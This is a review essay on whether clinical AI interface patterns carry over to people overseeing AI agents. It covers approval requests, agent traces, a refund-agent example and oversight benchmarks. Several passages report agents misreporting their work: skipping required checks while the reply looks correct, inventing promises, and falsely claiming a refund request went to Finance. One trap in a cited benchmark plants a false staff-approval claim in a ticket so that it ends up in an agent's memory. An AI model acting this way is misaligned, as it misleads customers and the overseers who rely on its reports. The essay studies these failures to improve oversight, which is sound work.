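# Interface design patterns for clinical AI and whether they carry over to the oversight of AI agents

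## What clinicians and reviewers of AI agents are asked to judge

Clinical AI interfaces show doctors, nurses and other health professionals what a predictive or generative model has produced about a patient. Over about ten years, designers have developed recurring patterns for where to put a prediction, how to show its uncertainty, how much to say about the reasons, and how to word a recommendation. People now also check the work of AI agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or code. Researchers have studied the interfaces for this work far less. Whether the clinical patterns would help these reviewers depends on how similar the two kinds of checking are.

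### A sepsis screen and a payment screen

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues. Doctors in intensive care treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluid and with vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure, and may later have to remove excess fluid with diuretics. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and clinical guidelines do not settle how much is right for a given patient. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, built several prototype screens for this decision. On one, the physician picks a plan, and the screen shows the risk of death for similar past patients who received it, how many of the 100 most similar patients received it, and whether the risk differs significantly from that under other plans. A simpler prototype recommends a single treatment.

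In the version that Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested on 228 US critical care physicians in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, the model produces that recommendation by finding the 100 past cases most like the present one and grouping them by which of twelve treatment combinations the patient received. It then recommends the combination with the lowest share of in-hospital deaths. A physician who reads the advice has to judge whether those past cases resemble the current patient. She also has to allow for the fact that doctors chose the past treatments for reasons, so a low death rate may partly reflect which patients received the treatment. The physicians in the experiment took a median of 106 seconds per case. Hospitals have not adopted treatment recommenders of this kind, which Sivaraman and colleagues attribute to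 concerns about bias and a poor fit with how experts already decide.

A user may give an AI agent a task and do something else while it works. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) used the task of working out how much a family of two adults and two small children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, compared with day tickets for four visits a year. The agent opens web pages, finds the prices, calculates the saving and reports it. If the family had also told it to buy the cheaper option, they might return to find it waiting for them at the payment page. The agent in Google's Chrome browser handles purchases in much this way. It lists its steps in a work log and tries to pause before a purchase or payment, either to get permission or to let the user complete the step (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic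 Capabilities in Chrome*).

The payment page shows a seller and an amount, and both may be in order even if the agent made an error earlier in the task. In half of the twelve completed runs of the aquarium task, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Errors like these are silent defects because no failed test or warning reveals them. The physician can examine the patient again, but most of what the family knows about the agent's work comes from the agent, unless they open the aquarium's website and repeat the task themselves.

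### Forms of clinical decision support

The sepsis screen is clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific alerts, predictions or recommendations. The term is used loosely. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance*, cites a 2014 list that includes computerized reminders, order sets, documentation templates and diagnostic support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which of these functions fall outside the legal definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that software that analyses medical images does not qualify for that exemption. This legal distinction matters less for screen design than what the clinician has to decide, which varies a good deal with the form of support.

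An alert interrupts a clinician to warn that a patient may be getting worse, and the clinician must decide whether to look now or carry on. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) argues that emergency departments should judge sepsis alerts not only by predictive accuracy but also by whether care changes safely, with faster antibiotics and a tolerable number of warnings. It cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies that linked alert systems to lower mortality. Sivaraman and colleagues, however, call the gains from early-detection tools modest, largely because the tools do not consistently change what clinicians do.

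A risk score estimates the chance of an outcome, and the clinician decides whether that chance is high enough to act on. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (Sheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers on clinical AI screens, points out that a clinician may not know whether a predicted probability is high or low without seeing the predictions for other patients. An image finding marks a region of a scan, for instance with brighter colours laid over a chest CT, and the radiologist can compare the mark with the anatomy underneath it.

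Of the outputs clinicians review, drafted text is the most similar to an agent's. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google that interviews a patient, then writes a clinical note and a proposed message with a diagnosis and next steps. A physician edits both and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. The physician has to notice omissions as well as errors. In one draft reproduced in the paper, the note left out that the patient's care might need to move to a hospital ward, and a reader could not have known this from the rest of the text.

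### Traces and approval requests

A trace is an inspectable record of an agent's stated reasoning, actions and results. It may include the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, citations and screenshots. The agent's stated reasoning may not match what drove its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how the overseer's job has grown from checking one output, such as a risk score, to following a stream of intermediate steps that arrives faster than anyone can properly review it.

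In an approval request, an agent pauses and asks a person to allow or refuse an action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that after enough of these requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This approval fatigue resembles alert fatigue in hospitals, where clinicians pay less attention to warnings after seeing many of little value. Some agents do not pause at all. A survey of shopping agents in The Next Web found only three whose documentation described both a working checkout and a clear stop before the agent spends money.

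### Agent users and safety reviewers

One of the two people who may read a trace is the agent user, who gave the agent its task and also checks the work. The same person therefore wants the job finished and has to be ready to stop it. On a working day, the agent user starts tasks, turns to something else, and comes back to answer requests and read results. Anthropic classified 17% of Claude Code sessions as operating software, 14% as planning or exploring, and 13% as analysis or prose, with changes to code among the other categories. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users tend to stop approving each step, let the agent run for longer, and interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

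A safety reviewer examines an AI system's outputs and actions for unsafe behaviour. The reviewer usually did not set the task and may know little about what the user wanted. Published accounts give little detail about the routine, so any description of it is partly inference. The reviewer would open traces from other people's tasks, many of them finished, decide whether anything in them was unsafe, and pass on the doubtful ones. The nearest description comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend audits in which reviewers go back over past approvals and compare an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions. They also recommend that overseers should not benefit from approval of the output, whereas an agent's user does by definition.

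In what follows, "reviewer" on its own covers anyone who judges an AI's output or action, clinicians included.

### What a design pattern is

A design pattern is a reusable solution to a recurring design problem, stated with the conditions in which it applies. The idea comes from architecture, where Christopher Alexander and his co-authors set it out in *A Pattern Language* (1977). Software engineers later adopted it, followed by interface designers. Sheng and colleagues describe the usual format of a pattern as a name, a problem that determines when to use it, a solution, and its benefits and drawbacks.

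One of the twelve clinical patterns in their collection, "Patient with References", addresses the problem that clinicians cannot remember the normal range for every laboratory test and vital sign. The interface shows the established range beside the patient's value, or highlights the abnormal stretches on a chart, so the clinician can pick out an abnormal result without having to remember the range. The pattern combines a patient's measurement with a reference range, which are two "information entities", or kinds of information an AI interface can show.

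A guideline is less specific than a pattern about what should appear on the screen. "Reduce the user's memory load", a rule that Sheng and colleagues quote from the interface designer Theo Mandel, is good advice for both a hospital chart and a ticket machine, but the designer of either still has to work out what to draw. A pattern applies less widely but gives the designer a usable answer, though it can carry assumptions from the place where designers first used it. The evidence for the clinical patterns consists of published designs whose creators gave reasons for them, interviews with 12 health professionals, and workshops with 14 interface designers. This is good evidence that the patterns make sense to the people who would use them, but it does not measure whether clinicians make fewer mistakes.

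### How to tell whether a reviewer is doing well

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. For example, a physician might order the fluid an AI recommends although the patient's lungs are already filling. Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, as when the family approves a total based on posted prices and refuses one based on a guess. Calibration, for a model or a human reviewer, is the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is correct. If a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred diagnoses, about eighty should be right.

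Clinicians do not always accept or reject a recommendation outright, and sometimes choose something close to it. In the sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues had five specialists rate every possible treatment for each case. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose one of the best-rated options in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always following the advice would have produced a figure of 31.8%. Some of the physicians' behaviour looks like automation bias, since they picked the exact recommended plan far more often than unaided physicians did (26.8% against 8.0%), with no clear difference between good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, physicians who chose a neighbouring plan, such as the same fluid with one vasopressor where the model proposed several, did much better than those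 who chose something further away. Counting only how often physicians followed or refused the advice would miss this difference.

An approval request with only two buttons doesn't allow that kind of adjustment, and some people who tried the agent in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked for another option. Chrome's agent offers one, a button that lets the user take over the task.

Accuracy, speed and confidence need separate measurement because each can improve while another gets worse. If an agent completes 90% of its tasks correctly, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 90% of the time and work very fast, but will catch no errors. Overall accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also report how reviewers did on the faulty outputs alone. A shorter review may mean that the display is clearer or that the reviewer has stopped reading, and Mitchell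 and colleagues suggest that organisations treat falling review times with an unchanged approval rate as a possible sign of waning attention. Confidence matters because it affects whether a reviewer looks again or asks a colleague before approving. The three measures diverged when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new trace display on twelve people, who found errors faster, were not meaningfully more accurate, and felt more confident in the agent when they had missed its mistake.

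### What might carry over

Designers of agent screens need to work out which parts of a clinical pattern depend on human perception and attention, and which depend on the medical task. Patient with References has both. Putting a value next to its normal range helps nurses and people reading an agent's trace for the same reason: people have limited memories and compare things more easily side by side. But the range exists because medicine has established what is normal for a blood test, and nobody has an equivalent range for how many websites an agent should visit before it buys an aquarium pass. Almost no studies have tested the same pattern on both clinicians and reviewers of agents, so claims about whether patterns carry over rest mostly on inference from one setting to the other.

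There are three competing views on whether the clinical patterns carry over to AI agents. Sheng and colleagues hold that designers in other fields can reuse the patterns if they substitute their own field's information and rework the justifications, although their worked examples are climate risk and stock prices. Mitchell and colleagues think that findings on attention and automation apply to agents, but that no display will be enough without changes to training, workload and the choice of overseers. The third view borrows from the way physicians supervise other clinicians. Vedadi and colleagues have the AI prepare a case and a physician authorise it later, before any advice reaches the patient. This asynchronous oversight could in principle be used to hold an agent's finished work until an accountable person signs it off.

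## The case for reusing clinical display patterns

Sheng and colleagues give designers of agent screens a set of existing solutions, each with reasons and most with a warning about when it fails. They wrote for designers who know little medicine and work with clinicians who often can't say what they want a screen to show. Agent designers probably have a harder version of this problem, because few people have reviewed agents long enough to form settled habits that a designer could copy.

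### How Sheng and colleagues built the collection

They screened 2,168 papers, included 43 in their review, and recorded what kinds of information the screens showed and how designers had arranged it. In the interviews, which took about an hour each, they asked health professionals when each pattern would help and what a designer should watch for. Many of the warnings come from these answers. In the workshops, designers with experience of health interfaces used the patterns to sketch a screen for a project of their own.

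One of them, whom the paper calls Jack, was designing a screen to monitor patients for complications after surgery and knew little about medicine or AI. He started with four things clinicians wanted: to find high-risk patients, see their raw data, learn why the AI rated the risk as high, and have statistics to back up its reasons. He matched each need to kinds of information and drew a first version, which showed the AI's most important features in a separate panel. When he went through the patterns, he moved these features next to the patient's values because the panel repeated data already on the screen. On a last pass, he used the patterns as a checklist and added a column of normal ranges. Another participant also added normal ranges and said that the clinicians had never asked for them, perhaps because they thought the need too obvious to mention.

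### Five groups of information

The patterns combine 15 information entities, which Sheng and colleagues sort into five groups. The *AI input* group covers what the model received about the patient, such as laboratory tests or a scan, and statistics on the same features in a cohort of comparable patients. The *AI output* group covers the result, the model's confidence in it, statistics on results across a cohort, and the model's general performance, such as its accuracy.

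*Explanations* come in four kinds. Feature attributions show how much each input counted for or against this result. Case-based explanations show past patients who resemble the current one, or who differ in some way and received a different result. Global feature importance ranks the inputs across all patients. Partial dependence shows how the prediction changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed. To calculate it for blood pressure, an analyst sets every patient in the dataset to the same pressure, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other pressures.

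*External knowledge* consists of reference ranges and published research from outside the model and its data. *Metadata* describes the task, the dataset and the model.

### The twelve patterns

The first six patterns in the table show two kinds of information in one view. The other six concern which information appears at what time, and what the user can change.

| Pattern | Problem | Solution | Limits that Sheng and colleagues give |
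|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-Forecast Juxtaposition | Clinicians want to compare a patient's past course with the predicted one | Draw history and forecast on one chart, or past and predicted events on one timeline | None |
| Confidence-Enhanced Prediction | In high-risk decisions, clinicians want to know how sure the model is | Put the confidence beside the prediction, or overlay an interval | None |
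| Contextual Feature Attributions | A patient has too many features for a clinician to pick out the important ones | Show each attribution beside its value or on top of it | Overlays can mix up the two kinds of data, so users should be able to turn them off |
| Composed PDPs (partial dependence plots) | Clinicians can't tell whether a partial dependence curve is reliable | Align the curve with a chart of how many patients had each value | Users need to know a fair amount about AI |
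| Patient vs Cohort | A clinician may not know whether a value or prediction is high or low | Mark the patient on the cohort's distribution | A badly chosen cohort can introduce bias |
| Patient with References | Nobody remembers the normal range for every feature | Show the value with its established range | None |
| Delayed Prediction | Clinicians who see the prediction first may be swayed by it | Reveal it after they enter a preliminary judgement | It takes time, and urgent warnings should appear at once |
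| Hiding Explanations by Default | Complex explanations distract and take time to read | Open them on demand, typically when the clinician and the AI disagree | Simple formats, such as highlighted regions of a scan, may not need hiding |
| What-if Analysis | Clinicians want to know how a change in treatment or condition would affect the outcome | Let them alter the inputs and see the new prediction | Features change together, so altering one alone can mislead |
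| Input-Explanation Visual Linking | Clinicians go back and forth between attributions and records | Draw a visible link from each attribution to the data behind it | Some users need training to read the links |
| Interactive Cohort Selection | Clinicians need a suitable group for comparison | Let them select patients from an overview and update the statistics | Users may select the wrong group |
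| Metadata on Demand | Details of datasets and models overwhelm users | Put them behind a button | Critical details, such as where the training data came from, may need to stay visible |

The three patterns without limits are not necessarily safer than the others. For example, a confidence figure can mislead if the model is badly calibrated, and experiments are needed to find out whether showing it helps. The interviews provided more information about Delayed Prediction. Nine of the 12 professionals thought it might help novices most, and one, a clinician with one year of experience, expected to make premature assumptions after hearing that a model was very accurate. Three said a high risk of sepsis should appear immediately.

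### A rule for moving patterns to other fields

To use a pattern in another field, a designer first keeps the information entities that still apply and replaces the rest. The designer then describes the pattern's data by type. For example, a patient's risk score over the past 15 hours and its forecast become a numerical series with a known part and a predicted part, and any field with such a series can use the same chart. Sheng and colleagues add that the designer must then rewrite the justification for each pattern, because the original reasons refer to clinical needs.

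Their first example is a screen for predicting climate risk. Most kinds of explanation still apply, but the external knowledge changes. An environmental scientist might want results from traditional numerical simulations, or news reports, instead of reference ranges. Past and forecast air quality can share a chart, just as a patient's history and forecast do. Their second example is the stock market, where they consider Confidence-Enhanced Prediction critical for judging risk. They adapt the same forecast chart to show prices.

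They expect Delayed Prediction to fit the stock market badly because traders have to decide quickly. If an investor must write down her own forecast before she sees the model's, the price may move in the meantime. The professionals who wanted sepsis warnings at once had the same objection, so in this case knowing the pattern's limit is as useful in the new field as knowing the pattern.

There are good reasons to expect the rule to work fairly widely. Clinical work is varied, and Confidence-Enhanced Prediction already appears in risk screening, diagnosis, treatment planning and pathology, with data ranging from survival curves to tissue images. Several of the justifications concern limits on memory, attention and time, which exist in any office. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about agents in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*. They derived 14 principles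 from 106 papers, many of them about older, scripted agents, and maintain that such principles last because they describe the relationship between a person and an agent, whatever the technology. But their principles are broad, such as making an agent's intent transparent, and broad principles transfer more easily than a particular chart does.

The two worked examples, climate and stock-market models, are also fairly easy cases because they produce predictions that a person reads before deciding what to do, as a clinician does. An agent proposes an action and will carry it out itself if the reviewer agrees.

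### The rule applied to a customer refund

Sheng and colleagues do not discuss agents, so applying their rule to one is an inference that nobody has tested. The example comes from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which reproduces a customer-support agent's reply. The customer pays $899 a month for a plan whose analytics feature doesn't work, and wants a refund. The agent may refund up to $500 on its own authority. It verified the account, opened a ticket for a billing administrator, and told the customer that the administrator would review the ticket and process the refund within one business day.

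Suppose the administrator sees this as an approval request on her screen. In the first step of the rule, the customer's account and messages replace the patient's record, and the proposed refund and reply replace the prediction. Past refunds replace the cohort, and the company's refund policy replaces the reference ranges.

**Comparisons.** For agent oversight, the Patient with References pattern becomes a comparison of the agent's action with policy limits, such as $899 shown next to the $500 limit. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk with a written refund procedure, and its cases include orders past the refund deadline, orders that belong to someone else, and orders already refunded. A screen could show the purchase date beside the deadline, the name on the order beside the requester's name, and earlier refunds beside the new one. This pattern needs the least alteration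 of the twelve because the policy supplies the limits.

Company policy is a less settled reference than the normal range for potassium, though. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), large refunds need an approval from Finance that does not exist, and the agent fails if it promises the refund or claims to have passed the request on. In another, the operator instructs the agent never to say that a refund was denied, but to say that the request is with Finance, even though the policy rules out the refund and nobody has sent Finance anything. In both tasks, a display could correctly show the amount beside its limit while the agent told the customer something false, so the reviewer also has to see the reply.

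For agents, Patient vs Cohort would compare an action with the agent's usual actions, for instance by marking a new refund on a chart of past ones. A refund of $899 might stand out among all refunds but look ordinary among refunds to customers on the same plan. Interactive Cohort Selection would let the administrator switch between those groups, but she might settle on the one that makes the refund look normal. Some of the professionals Sheng and colleagues interviewed liked cohort displays because these made their own clinical experience visible. A new reviewer of agents has no such experience to check the chart against, and the agent's usual behaviour may be wrong. If it has skipped the eligibility check for months, another skipped check will look typical.

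One version of Trajectory-Forecast Juxtaposition handles separate events, showing a patient's past diseases and predicted future ones on one timeline. For the refund, the timeline would show the steps the agent has completed and those it plans. The layout transfers easily, but the original pattern has no control for removing a step, which the administrator can do with a plan but not with a forecast.

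A diagnosis is one claim, so one confidence figure can go with it. An action such as "Refund this customer $899" depends on several claims: that the account belongs to the person asking, that the feature failed, that the policy covers the failure and that the amount is correct. The agent might be sure who owns the account but be guessing about the policy. The Confidence-Enhanced Prediction pattern would therefore need a figure for each claim, and somebody would have to check that the figures are calibrated.

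Contextual Feature Attributions carries over less well to AI agents. In a clinical model, software calculates how much each input contributed to the result. An agent built on a language model usually gives its reasons in prose. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) points out that visible reasoning helps oversight only to the extent that it is faithful to the agent's internal process. A designer who replaces the attributions with the agent's stated reasons is showing users the agent's own account instead of a measurement, though the two may look much alike on screen.

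Input-Explanation Visual Linking is more robust because it helps even if the agent's stated reason isn't what led to its decision. If the agent's reason is that the analytics feature failed, the screen can link that sentence to the service log. The administrator can then check whether the feature failed, which is most of what she needs to know to decide on the refund.

**Exploring alternatives.** In the reproduced reply, the agent asked whether the customer wanted a full refund or one covering only the period when the feature was broken. What-if Analysis would let the administrator see the effect of a partial refund. If the feature was down for half the month, the refund falls to $449.50, which is within the agent's own authority. The clinical warning about input features that change together applies here too, because a new amount requires a new message to the customer. Running the agent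 again with its tools connected may also issue a real refund, a problem with no clinical equivalent because recalculating a patient's risk doesn't affect the patient. The screen must therefore simulate the alternative or run it in an isolated copy of the system.

Composed PDPs has the weakest counterpart. A designer could plot the share of requests the agent refunds without asking at each dollar amount, above a chart of how many requests it has had at that amount. That might show whether the agent respects the $500 limit and where there are too few cases to tell. Producing the curve would take many test runs, and the result would suit a developer or a safety reviewer better than an administrator with one ticket to answer.

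**What to show, and when.** With Delayed Prediction, the administrator would read the customer's message and the policy, enter the refund amount she thinks is right, and only then see the agent's proposal. The promised turnaround of one business day leaves enough time for this, which a trade or a sepsis alert would not. She would also repeat much of the agent's work, so a company might reserve the pattern for large refunds or a sample of cases. Experiments can test whether judging first leads to better decisions.

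Hiding Explanations by Default could do real harm in agent oversight. Sheng and colleagues justify the pattern by arguing that when the clinician and the AI agree, the result is often enough on its own. For an agent, the closest equivalent to the hidden explanation is the trace, and some errors appear only there. In Mohammadi's support desk, an agent can refund the correct amount without first checking eligibility. The reply to the customer is the same as in a correct run, so an administrator who sees only the request and the reply has nothing to disagree with and no reason to open the trace.

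Mohammadi measured this with AI models in the reviewer's place. He copied correct runs, inserted a single fault into each copy, and compared how often a model flagged the faulty copies and the originals. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, a model that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. People may do worse than this with a long trace, but they can't do better than chance on a fault that isn't on the screen. A safer version of the pattern would keep the required checks visible, mark any that the agent skipped, and collapse the rest of the trace.

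The trace is not enough by itself either. The model that checked every step often missed promises the agent had invented and added to its reply. It caught one of four such sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs.

Metadata on Demand carries over to agent oversight, and so does its warning. The administrator can do without the model's version number, but she needs to know what the agent can do. One task in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* requires the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of its tools can issue one. A reviewer looking at a list of the agent's tools could tell that any confirmation must be false.

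### Controls with no clinical counterpart

All twelve patterns help people interpret information, but none lets them act on the system that produced it. A clinician who rejects a prediction orders a different treatment, and the model plays no further part. Sheng and colleagues list human actions and inputs to the model among the questions they leave open.

Feng and colleagues started from agents instead. They examined the screens of 22 agent systems and found six patterns, of which only one, a visible sequence of the agent's thoughts, plans and actions, has much in common with the clinical set. The others are:

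- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it
- a "watch mode", in which the agent requires the user's direct supervision while it works with sensitive material such as a bank account
- rules that the user writes, including when the agent must ask for approval
- a memory that the user can inspect and correct
- a display showing that the agent is working in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do.

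The refund needs several of these. The administrator may press stop after the payment has gone out but before the agent has written to the customer, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open question whether the agent should then abort, finish its current step or undo the last one. She might also want a rule that refers the case of any customer with two refunds this year to her. A trap in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* shows why memory matters. A support ticket contains a customer's claim that a member of staff has already agreed to a full refund. An agent that stored this claim as a fact could act on it weeks later, and only someone able to read and edit its memory would find the source of the error.

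These six patterns have no more experimental support than the clinical ones. They describe what developers have built. Feng and colleagues also warn that users in watch mode may stop paying attention. Still, the clinical list alone would not prompt a designer to include a stop button.

### Earlier guidelines and patterns

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condensed 168 recommendations into 18 guidelines for any product with AI in it, such as "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". Forty-nine practitioners checked 20 popular products against the guidelines, including music recommenders, navigation apps and email filters. They found 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one, which suggests that the guidelines apply widely and that products often broke them. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*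 website now offers design patterns for each guideline.

An early draft of the 2019 guidelines included separate guidelines on telling the user when to take control and on falling back to a human. Amershi and colleagues found few examples of either, so they merged both into a guideline about limiting a service when the system is unsure what the user wants. That was reasonable for the autocomplete and shopping recommendations of the time, but handover is now central to the design of agents. Zhu and colleagues describe the 2019 guidelines as made mainly for bounded, discrete tasks. Amershi and colleagues also expected that high-risk fields, such as robot-assisted surgery and finance, might need their own guidelines.

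Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, studied one such field, the explanation of AI diagnoses in child health. Sheng and colleagues collected finished designs, but Schoonderwoerd's team started with what a clinician might need to know. The team listed 20 pieces of information from the medical literature, such as the evidence against a diagnosis or the result in similar cases. Six Dutch paediatricians rated them for a fictitious seven-year-old with signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The team then turned the list into 12 patterns, and the same paediatricians rated a mock-up of each.

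The two collections partly overlap, notably in their displays of supporting evidence, comparable patients and certainty. For certainty, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues chose a different format from the other collection, a five-point scale in words. They had planned to show a probability, but found that people could take 50% for a random guess, or assume that any figure below 50% meant another diagnosis was likelier. With several possible diagnoses, 40% may well be the highest. A designer who shows an agent's certainty about a refund as a percentage should expect similar misreadings.

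Their collection also includes a display of how often the system was right and wrong in similar cases. The paediatricians rated it the most helpful for judging when to trust the system, but Sheng and colleagues do not treat it as a separate pattern. It would suit the refund, where it would show the administrator how many of the agent's earlier requests above $500 turned out to be justified. The 2021 patterns do not, however, cover when a prediction should appear, which Sheng and colleagues added with Delayed Prediction.

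### Approval by designers and the quality of decisions

The paediatricians in Schoonderwoerd and colleagues' study filled in questionnaires about pictures in a booklet and did not use a working system to make diagnoses. Nearly all their ratings were high, which makes it hard to tell good displays from acceptable ones. The paper concludes that subjective ratings can only estimate the effects of explanations, and that researchers have to measure behaviour to determine them.

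Four years later, Sheng and colleagues assembled a larger collection of patterns from much the same kind of evidence. They worked from published papers because deployed systems are hard to access and rarely come with an explanation of their design. The collection therefore reflects what researchers thought worth building and writing up, and part of the justification for several patterns is that many earlier systems used them. It could include a display that clinicians learned to ignore after six months on a ward.

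In the workshops, the 14 designers said that the patterns gave them concrete solutions, and half of them used the patterns to simplify a crowded sketch. There was no comparison group working without the patterns. The designers had 40 minutes to draw, and clinicians did not use the resulting designs to make decisions. Seven of the designers had three years' experience or less, and inexperienced designers may welcome any structured help. Only one participant commented on using the patterns in other fields, saying that they might also inspire screens for sorting job applications.

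Another participant described a failure of remapping within medicine. Clinicians had told him that they wanted to see the evidence for and against an AI's decision, so he gave them feature attributions. They said they didn't work that way and preferred published research. Both are reasonable interpretations of "evidence", and he learned which one the clinicians meant only by showing them his version. It is just as unclear what the administrator would count as evidence for a refund, and an agent designer has fewer experienced reviewers to ask.

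Reviews of the wider field report the same shortage of testing. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) points to a lack of human-centred evaluation in healthcare, and *Overview of basic design recommendations for user-centered explanation interfaces* says it is still unknown which explanations serve users best and how to design the screens for them. It is therefore also uncertain how well these clinical patterns would work if they were reused for overseeing agents.

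The patterns can still serve as a starting point. Showing a refund next to its limit takes little work and is unlikely to hurt, but collapsing the trace could hide the only sign of an error, so designers should test that change first. Mohammadi's method would suit such a test if people replaced the AI models. Half the administrators would review refunds with the pattern and half without it, and each faulty refund would have a matching correct one. If the pattern only made administrators more suspicious, the comparison would show them rejecting more of the correct refunds too.

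## The case that lessons about attention carry over but displays do not suffice

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. They worry more about refund administrators who have spent a year approving an agent's refunds than about the same administrators in an experiment that might last an afternoon. In their view, a better screen cannot restore a skill that the reviewer has lost. They want developers to build agents around reviewers' mental limits, and they want deploying organisations to protect reviewers' skills.

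They report no new experiment. The argument joins findings from several fields, and some of its steps have much better support than others.

### From one output to a stream of actions

Text and code from a language model are harder to check than a risk score because there may be no single correct answer. An agent may also call a tool with the wrong settings or misreport the result, and later steps then build on the mistake.

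The record of agents' work can be very long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a team of five agents had to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and a user who wanted to check the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

Checking only the answer is risky, as Passi and Singh saw in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to stand for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check, and the researchers found the error only when they looked at the method. This is one case, but it agrees with Mohammadi's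 finding that some faults leave the final reply unchanged.

The person who has to follow the stream usually has other things to do. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises the use of force; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback for training. An agent user may do all three while trying to finish her own task. Mitchell and colleagues do not measure how much her stake in the result affects what she approves.

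*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) provides direct evidence that users take shortcuts. It studied experienced software developers who use coding agents. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. But some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The study does not establish that these developers were more careful before they had agents.

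### Bainbridge's irony

Mitchell and colleagues base their claim that reviewers decline over time on *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge argued that as a machine takes over more of the work, its operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on. The operator is then poorly prepared to step in when the machine fails. As the machine improves, the failures the operator has to handle also become rarer and more unusual.

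In this account, operators lose situation awareness within minutes and skill over months. Situation awareness means perceiving and understanding the current state of the system. A user who leaves an agent alone for twenty minutes has lost some of it by the time she returns, and a good summary of the agent's steps could help her catch up. With skill, the refund administrator recognises a suspicious request because she used to handle refunds herself. Her successor, hired after the agent arrived, may never learn to, and no summary can supply that experience. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same point about AI oversight in general, that people stay competent through practice and lose that practice when AI does the work.

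Bainbridge wrote decades before AI agents, so applying her argument to them is an analogy. Studies of clinicians offer a closer test, because researchers can measure how well clinicians perform with and without AI.

### Skill loss among clinicians

During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like one. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies performed without the software at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma, a common precancerous polyp, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Every doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues told The Hospitalist that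 they had expected a small effect at most, and that the fall was steeper in centres that started with higher detection rates.

Sánchez considers this a signal that needs confirmation, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes. For example, once the software was available, the patients doctors examined without it may have differed from earlier patients.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway with 13 doctors and 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

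| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the software was statistically significant. After the software was removed, their results, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before they had it.

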